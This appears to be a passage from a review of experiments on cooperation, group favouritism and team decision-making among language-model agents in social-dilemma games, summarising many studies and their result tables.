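Selection increased cooperation in CoopEval's repeated games but destroyed it in these larger groups, even though players in both could respond to earlier play. CoopEval's games had only two or three players, who could see each other's actions. Withholding cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the player who defected, whereas in an anonymous group of 64 it hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. This difference may explain the opposite results, although the two studies also used different models and instructions.

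### A habit of paying the fair share

A population can also succeed without its members responding to their situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with probability p.

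An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If every player contributes this amount, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40 × (1 − p) on average. The two options leave players with the same average amount when p is 0.5. When p is 0.1, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, so the group does better not to contribute. When p is 0.9, it leaves each with only 4 on average, so the group should contribute.

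Six copies of the same model played this game at eleven levels of risk. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) contributed about 20 units per player at every level above zero, and their average contributions at risks below and above 50 per cent differed by at most 0.2 units. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, contributed much more than its share. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and the contribution could help nobody. A strong aversion to losing everything might make it reasonable to contribute 20 units even at a low risk, but it would not explain these zero-risk contributions.

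The original instructions may have encouraged this. They called the pot a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and never told the agents what to aim for. More neutral wording made little difference. The researchers then told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered, with the following results.

| Average contribution when only the agent's own payoff matters | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
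|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Equal contributions that maximise the group's average payoff | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When there was no risk, most of the models now contributed nothing or almost nothing. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Telling a model to look after its own payoff therefore does not always make it free-ride, although it did in CoopEval's one-round games. A target and a fixed number of rounds suggest an equal split, which a model can work out even when nobody mentions it.

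Misjudging the risk was not the only cause of the models' mistakes. Under the original instructions, the researchers separately asked some agents whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. A correct answer to a question about strategy is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do.

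To test whether agents respond to others, the researchers placed one model with five scripted players. If those players never contribute, the model cannot reach the target alone, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model. In both cases, the model should contribute nothing. An agent that does not know its partners might sensibly contribute at first, but not once further contributions can no longer affect the outcome. After that point, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped almost completely, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing, wasting between 8 and 16 units per game. The instructions did not include the running total, so some of this waste may have come from addition errors.

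Most models responded to their partners in simple ways, but hardly at all to the risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions across the games with partners who always contributed the same amount. The risk accounted for at most 5 per cent, even including its interaction with partner type. If the models had always maximized their own payoff, the risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

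Testing only copies of one model at high risk would not distinguish agents that understand the game from agents that always pay 2 units, because six of either kind would behave identically and succeed. Groups can also succeed while wasting units. Groups of Gemini and groups of Grok both reached the target in every game, but across all levels of risk Gemini agents kept 20 units on average and Grok agents only 5, because Grok agents continued paying after the pot was full.

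A group whose members contribute only their exact share can fail when one player is replaced by another that gives slightly less. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. Five Gemini agents that contribute their exact share add 100 units, so the group misses its target by 2. These mixed groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents never failed. Claude and Grok groups coped better with a Qwen agent because they contributed more than necessary, which gave them a safety margin.

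The free-rider's advantage also depends on how widely agents compare their earnings. Within a group, the player that contributes least earns most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents, in which lower earners copied higher ones, Qwen3-235B spread most. At a risk of 90 per cent, this selection led to success in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed many groups of six, Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk, because a low contributor also earns less when its groups fail. This does not contradict Willis and colleagues, who kept the population the same and enlarged the groups. Having more groups lets agents copy members of successful ones, whereas enlarging a group reduces the effect of each player's contribution on its own result.

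This experiment had only ten games per condition and used a single wording for the statement about the agent's own payoff. It covered five models in one game, so the results do not show that language models in general ignore the stakes.

### Why there is no single level of cooperation

A model can cooperate in one game and rarely in another, so it makes little sense to call it cooperative without naming the game. DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake in every run of the fishery and contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens in the seven-player public goods game. In Li and Shirado's one-round games, it contributed to the public good 23 per cent of the time and cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 3 per cent of the time. The fishery let agents talk and gave them a reason to preserve the lake for later rounds. The seven-player game also had later rounds, as well as a way to reward contributors. The one-round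 games had none of these features, so DeepSeek-V3 had much less reason to cooperate.

The instructions can matter just as much. A few words changed Claude's public goods strategies from mostly cooperative to mostly selfish, and several models stopped paying at zero risk when told that only their own payoff counted. But models also behave differently under the same instructions. In Huynh and colleagues' game, one model paid its exact share, another stopped just before the end and a third gave away nearly everything.

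Experiments that compare a team with a single agent therefore need to use the same model, instructions and game for both. They should also vary the stakes to test whether the agents are only following a habit, such as splitting equally, that no voting rule would change.

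## Do the human motives behind group behaviour have a counterpart in language-model agents?

Psychologists explain the discontinuity effect by human motives such as greed and fear. A language model may have no such feelings, but groups of agents could still behave like groups of people, because an agent can act as a greedy or frightened person would without feeling anything. The survival of a shared resource depends on what its users do, so the claim that agents lack social motives is easiest to test as a claim about behaviour. If it is true, an agent whose payoffs and instructions stay the same should make the same choice whether it plays alone, belongs to a group or faces one. Several experiments contradict this prediction, although none of them had a team of agents make a joint move in a social dilemma.

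### Possible sources of group behaviour in a model

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, including accounts of wars, football rivalries and psychology experiments. A model may therefore reproduce how people behave in groups, or how they describe that behaviour. Developers then train models to give answers that people approve of, which could make an agent too ready to go along with its teammates, but also reluctant to treat anyone worse because of a group label. An experimenter may also instruct an agent to maximise its group's payoff, and an agent that follows this instruction needs no other motive to compete.

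These sources predict different behaviour for each of the human causes.

| Human cause | If the source is human text | If it is training for agreeable answers | If it is an instruction to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of other groups | An agent competes more when the prompt describes its opponent as a group | It competes only when the prompt calls the other side hostile | It competes when the payoffs or the opponent's past moves make this worthwhile |
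| Greed backed by fellow members | Discussion favours competing over cooperating, as it does among people | An agent follows its teammates in either direction | It competes whenever this pays, whatever its teammates say |
| Reduced identifiability | Anonymity makes an agent more selfish | Anonymity makes little difference | Anonymity matters only if it prevents retaliation |
| Favouring one's own group | A label is enough | An agent follows its group's example, or refuses to discriminate | It favours members only if their points count towards its goal |

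All three sources may affect the same agent, and a result will often fit more than one column. Experiments are most informative when they change only one thing, such as a label or the record of earlier rounds, and keep the payoffs and instructions the same.

### Favouring one's own group

Psychologists often study favouritism towards one's own group with "minimal groups", in which they sort people by an arbitrary label and ask them to divide points between a member of each group. People tend to give more to their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found the same tendency among 64 agents in two groups, but it vanished when they told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. They attribute the favouritism to patterns in human text and its disappearance to a learned norm about how to treat people. This is plausible, but they inferred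 both causes from the agents' behaviour and did not vary the model's training.

An agent gives up nothing by favouring its own group in this task. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still favour their group when they have something to lose. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds in which each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. In one version it had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep some or all of them.

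Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus those it gave to the outsider. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent can see the group labels but not the record of earlier rounds. The history effect is how much further it rises when the agent can also see that record.

Twelve of fifteen OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than 3 points in the costless version. When giving became costly, the median label effect for these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. The history effect was usually small in the costless version but reached about 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen models in the costly one. It also extended to strangers who carried a familiar label but had not taken part in any earlier round.

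Some of this history effect reflects greater generosity rather than a stronger preference for the agent's own group. An agent that keeps 6 points has only 4 left to give, so its favouritism cannot exceed 4. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. With one, they kept fewer than 3 on all but two models, which left more to give. The wording of the task also mattered. When Chen rewrote it in plain prose, the history effect on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero, though nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording.

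Chen explains the history effect as conformity, with agents doing what they have seen their group do. To test this, Chen replaced the real record with scripted ones. The table shows favouritism under four scripts for five of the eighteen models. A negative number means the agent gave more to the outsider. In the script for the last column, each group still favours its own members, but the particular insider has been stingy towards the agent and the particular outsider has been generous.

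| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone divides equally | Own group favours the other group | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All eighteen models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so, whereas an agent with a fixed loyalty would have favoured its group under every script. Chen points out that an agent that was only reciting the famous human result would not have reversed itself this way. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group.

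Gratitude could also explain part of the history effect, because in a population where each group favours itself, an agent receives most of its points from its own group. But most models still favoured their group when the record contained only the agent's own past choices, and so no gifts to repay. These agents may have been following a norm or just continuing a pattern in their input, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

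Chen also tested whether group bias persists without labels. Agents still favoured their own side when they saw familiar names without labels. When Chen also replaced the names with new ones, this favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, so the agents had been recognising individuals.

In populations that formed on their own, GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents never saw any favouritism to copy. When a script introduced favouritism, they copied it. The model would therefore have looked free of group bias if Chen had tested only populations that formed on their own. Claude Opus 5.5 only partly fits the conformity account, because it copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

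Labels alone can still divide a group when no individual loses by following them. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When the researchers visibly labelled each agent with its model family, the agents formed clusters that matched the labels. They did so even when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, but groups without labels did not split this way. Across these tasks, visible labels reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 per cent.

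This clustering may come from the need to coordinate rather than from loyalty, since agents that are trying to agree need something to coordinate on, and the labels were among the few visible differences between them. Either way, the result matters for any experiment on voting in teams of mixed models, because showing the agents one another's model names could create disagreement that the voting rule did not cause.

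Training can also suppress group favouritism. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) includes a minimal-group task in which the model GPT-OSS-120B sometimes refused to divide points by group. In one version, it refused 23.8 per cent of the time when it had no assigned personality, but only about 2 per cent when it had one, whether agreeable or disagreeable. The refusals look like a product of safety training. If so, giving agents a personality, as many simulations do, may remove this restraint.

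### Greed and the approval of fellow members

When people discuss a choice as a group, a majority that favours competing seems to prevail more reliably than one that favours cooperating, as in the three-person groups described earlier. An agent that merely tends to agree with its teammates should be equally likely to follow either majority.

Chen's scripts suggest that examples of favouring one's own group and examples of favouring an outsider have equal influence, although they tested observed behaviour and not discussion. GPT-4.1 favoured its own group by 6.4 points after seeing each group favour itself, and favoured the outsider by 6.4 points after seeing its own group favour the outsider. If team members influence one another in the same way, discussion will strengthen whichever view most of them already hold, so it would make a team more selfish only if most members leaned that way to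 begin with.

A group's approval can also make its members more tolerant of misconduct. In another of Chen's scripts, a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, and the agent could give up one point to disavow that member publicly. On 14 of 15 models, at least 96 per cent of agents did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share fell to 44 per cent on GPT-4.1, 42 per cent on GPT-4o and 8 per cent on o3. It also fell, though by less, when the group publicly condemned the cheat, so agents may partly have left the matter to the group once it had taken a position. The original disavowals are evidence that agents behave as if they had social motives, since giving up a point to disavow someone is hard to explain as an attempt to earn more.

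An instruction can make agents compete even when they have no one's approval to win. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, each among six copies of one small model. They were testing a theory that, in people, repeated dealings and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

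| Model | Everyone plays everyone, for their own score | Two teams play only each other, for the team's score | Two teams, everyone plays everyone, for both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 behaved as the theory predicts, but Cogito cooperated most when teams played only each other. Cogito also answered questions about the game less accurately, and Tonini and Galke suggest it did not understand the situation well enough to play strategically for its team.

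The results do not show that rivalry caused the extra cooperation, because the researchers changed both the tournament and the agents' goal. Two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while its partner earned nothing. A pair of teammates therefore earned their team 6 points if both cooperated, 5 if one did and 2 if neither did. For an agent trying to raise its team's score, cooperating with a teammate is always the better choice, so a match between teammates is no longer a dilemma. Six of the 15 matches in the combined tournament were between teammates, and most of the extra cooperation occurred in those matches. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experimenter would have to keep the team goal and remove the rival team.

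The first two columns of the table come closest to the human comparison between individuals and groups. When playing for a team against rivals, Phi-4 cooperated less, Qwen3 cooperated about the same amount and Cogito cooperated more. There was no consistent discontinuity effect, even though the change of goal gave agents an extra reason to compete with the other side. Each agent still chose its own moves, so the comparison tests the effect of being on a team, not of making decisions jointly.

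### Fear of another group

Agents become more hostile when their instructions describe a threat. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents in a simulated town into two arbitrary groups and let them plan, talk and act for three simulated days. Throughout, they told each agent that the other group did or did not threaten its safety and resources, or its values and traditions. Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts towards the other group. Threats to values and traditions had a weaker effect, and added little when combined with threats to safety and resources.

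The researchers also measured how the model's internal activity differed between hostile and non-hostile replies, then added that difference to its activity in new situations. The average hostility of its replies rose from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Doing the same with the activity that the threat statements produced also raised hostility, but much less. Threat and hostility therefore have identifiable counterparts inside the model that affect its behaviour, though the results don't show whether it feels afraid.

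People become warier when they learn that they are facing a group, even if no one tells them to feel threatened. This is the part of the human result that matters most here, but Abdurahman and colleagues did not test whether it holds for agents. They put the feeling of threat into the agents' input, so they tested only how agents respond to it.

Chen's agents responded to a hostile group differently depending on the model. In one script, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. GPT-4o then favoured its own group by 2.4 points more than before, GPT-5.1 by 2.0 points less, and there was no general effect across models. In another version, agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to join a neutral third group. Every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent left its own group under this persecution, mostly for the neutral one. Most dilemma experiments offer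 no such exit, so an agent that stays with its team in them may not be showing loyalty.

A closer test of fear would describe the same opponent to some agents as an individual and to others as a group, while keeping its moves and payoffs the same. If the agents competed more with the supposed group, learned expectations about groups would be a likely cause. None of these studies made that comparison.

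### Reduced identifiability

The evidence on anonymity is weaker still. Agents in CoopEval cooperated more when their partners could see their past behaviour, but they were told to maximise their own points, so a visible record gave them a selfish reason to cooperate. Chen's replacement names hid the identities of the agents receiving points, but not of the agent dividing them.

An experimenter could separate the effects of incentives from those of learned behaviour by using a single-round game in which nobody can retaliate. In such a game, telling an agent that its choice will remain anonymous does not change its payoff, so if the agent becomes more selfish, it is probably reproducing a human pattern. The experiment should vary anonymity towards teammates and opponents separately, because people competed more when they expected to be accountable to their own team.

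### Similar totals can hide different decisions

Agents that cooperate about as often as people do may not do so for similar reasons, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers used agents to repeat a large human experiment in which players on a network play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each round, a player makes a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applies to all of its neighbours. One network was a regular grid of 625 players, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The researchers also ran versions in which every player's neighbours changed each round.

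They tested nine models and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human data. Its agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Spread, people | Spread, agents |
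|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The averages are fairly close, partly because the researchers selected the model for its average. In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. The agents also followed different rules from people. A human player's chance of cooperating changed steadily with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and it also depended on the player's own last move. The agents often reacted more sharply, and on the fixed grid, those that had just defected responded in the opposite direction to humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some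 of the totals closer to the human data but did not correct these rules.

A researcher who knows only how often a group cooperates cannot predict how it will respond to a new rule. Suppose two large populations both cooperate 30 per cent of the time. In the first, 30 per cent of the players always cooperate and the rest never do. In the second, every player cooperates at random with a probability of 0.3. If the players expel everyone who defects in the first round, the first population will cooperate fully from then on, while the second will continue at 30 per cent.

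The model's training also affected its behaviour. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested two Llama models alongside versions that other developers had modified to weaken their alignment training, and the modified versions cooperated at different rates from the originals. The experiment does not show which part of the training was responsible, but it suggests that an agent's level of cooperation does not come only from human text.

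People in this experiment cooperated about 8 percentage points more when they kept the same neighbours than when their neighbours changed. The agents cooperated about 5 points more with fixed neighbours on the grid, but 5 points less on the uneven network. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar difference between people and much older models in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. When they placed players in a ring, people cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with random partners, whereas GPT-4 did the opposite and GPT-3.5 never established lasting cooperation.

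That study is now mainly of historical interest, and its title makes GPT-4 sound less responsive to its situation than it was. GPT-4 cooperated more when the benefits were large relative to the cost, and almost stopped cooperating when three of its four neighbours defected. The researchers also told the models to pretend to be human, so the experiment measured how well the models could imitate people rather than how they behave by default.

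Comparing behaviour over time is a stricter test than comparing a single average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve small, freely downloadable models with published human results. In a ten-round public goods game, people typically start by contributing about half of their endowment and end at about 15 per cent. Eight of eleven models started within ten percentage points of the human figure, but none finished that close. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less.

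Even when models' starting contributions match the human average, the cause may be different. The human average combines generous and selfish people, but two of the eight models contributed half with almost no variation between runs. This looks more like choosing the middle of the scale, much as agents in the game with a catastrophe contributed an equal share almost regardless of the risk. The contributions of a simple program that gave more when others did fell from 48 to 7 per cent, which was closer to the human decline than the results of ten of the eleven models.

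People usually contribute more when they can punish free-riders. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Evidence that a sanctioning system works among people is therefore not enough to predict that it will work among agents.

One model also appeared to cooperate less in the last round, as people usually do, but without the human reason for it. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma so that each player always did better by cooperating. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected 32 per cent of the time in the last. In the unmodified game, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Larger models may be less erratic, but experimenters should check for such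 effects before attributing a difference between teams and individuals to a social cause.

### Human findings worth testing

The human result with the best support among agents is that members act on what they take to be their group's norm. This suggests that a member will vote more often for whichever choice, restraint or overfishing, it sees its teammates make. Chen's agents only divided points, so an experiment with a shared resource could still contradict this hypothesis. The experiment should test both choices, because a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 may copy generosity more readily than selfishness.

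It is also reasonable to hypothesise that groups of agents, like human groups, compete more when they decide jointly and when their interests conflict more sharply, since an experimenter can vary both conditions without assuming anything about feelings. The size of the human effects is a poor guide to the size of any effect among agents. The human tendency to contribute less over time is also a poor guide to agents' behaviour, and most of the models in Bin Tareaf's benchmark did not show it.

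Sauermann and Glassmann explain the behaviour of unanimity teams by proposing that selfish members are also the stubborn ones. This explanation should be applied to agents with particular care, because none of the agent studies described here tested whether an agent that prefers low contributions is also less willing to give way. An experimenter could measure the two separately by first recording each agent's private preference, then counting how often it concedes to teammates who want to contribute more and to those who want to contribute less.

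## Do language-model agents cooperate less when they decide as a team than when they decide alone?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having the same language model play the same social dilemma twice, once as a single agent and once as a team whose discussion or votes produce one move. Tonini and Galke came close by giving agents a team goal, but each agent still chose its own moves. Other researchers have compared single agents with groups on moral judgements and on choices under risk, where no agent could gain at another's expense. This indirect evidence does not clearly show whether agents cooperate more or less when they decide as a team.

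### Moral judgements alone and in discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas from psychology, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. In the solo condition, an agent rated the harmful act from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement and to reconsider their positions if they saw reason to. Each agent in the group rated the act in every round and again in a private reflection at the end.

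Agents in groups found direct harm more acceptable than agents deciding alone did. The odds that an agent would rate such an act above any point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone. If a solo agent had an even chance of giving a rating above 4, a group member would have about a 64 per cent chance. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. When the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch that kills one person to save many, discussion made no significant difference.

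| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group, relative to solo |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 1.8 |

This is good evidence that discussion among copies of one model can change their judgement, but it does not show that they cooperate less. The agents had nothing to gain from either answer. They were judging whether an act was worth the harm to one person, and the concern for total welfare that favours such acts also favours cooperation in a public goods game. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each, a player that contributes everything has a net loss of 12 tokens, while the other three gain 8 each. An agent that counts everyone's payoff equally will contribute, so a team that became more utilitarian in this sense should cooperate more.

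The cause of the shift complicates this prediction. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates three influences on a moral choice: the weight given to consequences, the weight given to moral rules and a preference for not acting. An earlier study that used the same method with people attributed the entire group effect to a greater weight on consequences. In the models, the shift accompanied either less weight on moral rules or greater impartiality, meaning equal concern for strangers and for people close to the decision maker. A more impartial team might leave more fish for its rivals, but a team that gives less weight to rules might be quicker to break a catch limit it had agreed to.

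The agents in groups also wrote and read much more text than the solo agents, so longer consideration, rather than the other agents' influence, could have changed their ratings. The results for Qwen3 and QwQ are weak evidence against this explanation, because these reasoning models already work through a problem at length when alone and still gave higher ratings in groups. A stricter control would have a solo agent reconsider its own rating six times.

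### Discussion without polarization

When people discuss a decision as a group, they often move further in the direction the group already favoured, an effect called group polarization. If agents did the same, discussion would make a team that leaned slightly towards overfishing firmly favour it, and a team that leaned towards restraint more restrained.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, looked for polarization in a simulation based on a classic experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni. Four agents began with opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. They discussed a question until they agreed, then rated it again individually. Polarization would have raised the average rating above its starting value of 1.5. Across 24 runs with three models, the average fell by a mean of 0.09 points, with a standard deviation of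 0.56. The standard error is about 0.11, so the result is consistent with no average shift.

The agents mostly compromised. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2. When the researchers told each agent that it would rather say what it thought than take a middle position, the agents took two and a half times as many speaking turns, but their opinions did not become more extreme.

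The researchers assigned the starting opinions, and the agents may have given these up more easily than they would their own. In the moral experiment, copies of one model started from that model's own view. Copies that already agree have little to compromise on, so they could respond to discussion quite differently from a team with mixed views. The average shift was small, but the results varied a good deal. With one wording of the agents' profiles, the average was −0.44.

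Discussion can also make decisions worse when no one's interests conflict. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compares models' answers before a debate with a majority vote taken after it. On a set of common-sense questions, debate always reduced accuracy, and it could do so even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Giving a wrong answer is different from acting selfishly, but an experimenter who compares a single agent with a team that both talks and votes will not know whether the talking or the voting made the difference.

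### Pairs that share one risky choice

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents made a single joint move each round in a foraging game that 764 people had played earlier. Players choose among nine locations, where higher numbers offer larger rewards but a greater risk of being caught by a predator, which brings a fixed loss. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a location and the pair foraged at the midpoint. The researchers doubled the rewards and losses and split them equally, so each agent had the same stakes as when it played alone.

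All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave 800 of them cautious, neutral or bold personalities, which let them compare different kinds of pairs.

| Members of the pair | Average of their solo choices | Average of their choices when paired |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.18 | 6.93 |
| Bold and neutral | 5.82 | 5.76 |
| Bold and cautious | 5.15 | 5.67 |
| Neutral and cautious | 3.78 | 4.14 |

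Pairs of bold agents became slightly more careful, while pairs with a cautious member took more risk than their members' solo choices would suggest. Partners generally moved towards each other, and cautious agents moved further than bold ones. Among people, bold partners moved further. An experimenter who had tested only one kind of pair could have concluded that teams make agents more careful or more reckless, depending on the pair.

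The midpoint rule gave agents a reason to exaggerate. If its partner chose location 7, an agent that wanted to forage at location 3 should have chosen 1, to pull the midpoint as low as possible. Instead, the agents moved towards their partners, though not necessarily as a concession. Cautious agents had earned 7.7 points a round alone, while members of bold-and-cautious pairs earned 15.9, so a cautious agent may have learned that moving forward earned more points. Agents compromised more when doing so increased their rewards. Unlike people, they showed no detectable tendency to respond to a partner's latest move with one of their own.

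Every agent played alone first, so practice could also explain some of the change. Another 100 agents without assigned personalities chose 4.26 on average when alone and 4.01 in pairs, and earned almost the same in both. Pairing seems to have made little difference when the partners were alike.

None of this measures cooperation in a social dilemma. Partners always earned the same amount, so neither could free-ride on the other, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the pair. An experimenter could create a dilemma by adding a rival pair that draws on the same resource and keeping the rest of the design.

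### A group pot and a global pot

Kumar and colleagues placed groups of agents in real dilemmas, but each agent chose its own move. Their public goods game usually has ten players in two groups of five. Each player decides how many of ten tokens to keep and how many to put in a group pot and a global pot. The group pot doubles and goes to the player's own group, while the global pot grows by half and goes to all ten players.

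| Use of one token | Returned to the player | Returned to its whole group | Returned to the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group pot | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Global pot | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The table assumes groups of five, although the researchers' descriptions of this game also mention groups of four and eight.

With these numbers, the two pots do not separate loyalty to one's group from concern for everyone. The group pot produces the largest total, so an agent that wants the best result for all ten players will put everything there, as will an agent that cares only about its own group. If the global pot tripled contributions instead, each token in it would return 1.5 to the player's group and 3 in total. Agents loyal to their group would still choose the group pot, while impartial agents would choose the global one.

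The software also let group members exchange short messages before deciding. Kumar and colleagues did not report a comparison between games with and without this discussion, so their results don't show its effect. Each agent still allocated its own tokens, so the groups were populations rather than teams. Only 2.4 per cent of play in this game came close to the best joint outcome.

The experiment is relevant to how discussion might affect cooperation, because discussion adds reasoning. Li and Shirado found less cooperation among models that reasoned more, as did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Across the six games that Kumar and colleagues used, telling models to think step by step made no difference, and reasoning models did not clearly differ from ordinary ones. Telling agents to consider what other players might think brought play slightly closer to the best joint outcome. In a discussion,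 agents have more time to reason and learn what others think, so it is hard to predict from these results whether discussion would raise or lower cooperation.

Kumar and colleagues then had the same models analyse scientific data. Four teams, each of two or three agents with different roles, worked in sequence and drew on one shared budget for their computing. Adding a third member to a team slightly improved the accuracy and quality of the reports but made them less complete. The researchers did not test a single agent in place of any team, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding a third member.

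In one of the games, players withdraw tokens from a common pool to improve their own contribution to a group product, and the product fails if anyone's contribution is too poor. Models that withdrew more in that game produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. But behaviour in the games did not significantly predict how cooperative the agents' language was in team discussions. How much a team talks about sharing may therefore be a poor guide to how it uses a resource.

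### Why group size matters

A result for teams of three may not hold for larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the effect of group size with a naming game. In each encounter, two agents from a population each choose one of two words and earn points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run with the model itself.

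Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, as majority voting would. It also created preferences that individual agents did not have, and sometimes reversed the ones they did have. Single agents running on Llama 3.1 favoured the word "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". A majority vote among agents with fixed preferences cannot produce such a reversal, so the agents must have changed their choices in response to what they saw others do.

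Larger populations were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The results show that an experimenter cannot safely infer what a large group will do from one agent's preference or from a few small groups. How size affects free-riding remains untested here, because agents in this game gain nothing by failing to match.

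Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size across their games, although the return on a token in the group pot falls from 0.67 to 0.2 as a group grows from three members to ten. They caution that they tested a narrow range of group sizes. Willis and colleagues found much less cooperation in groups of 64 than in groups of 4.

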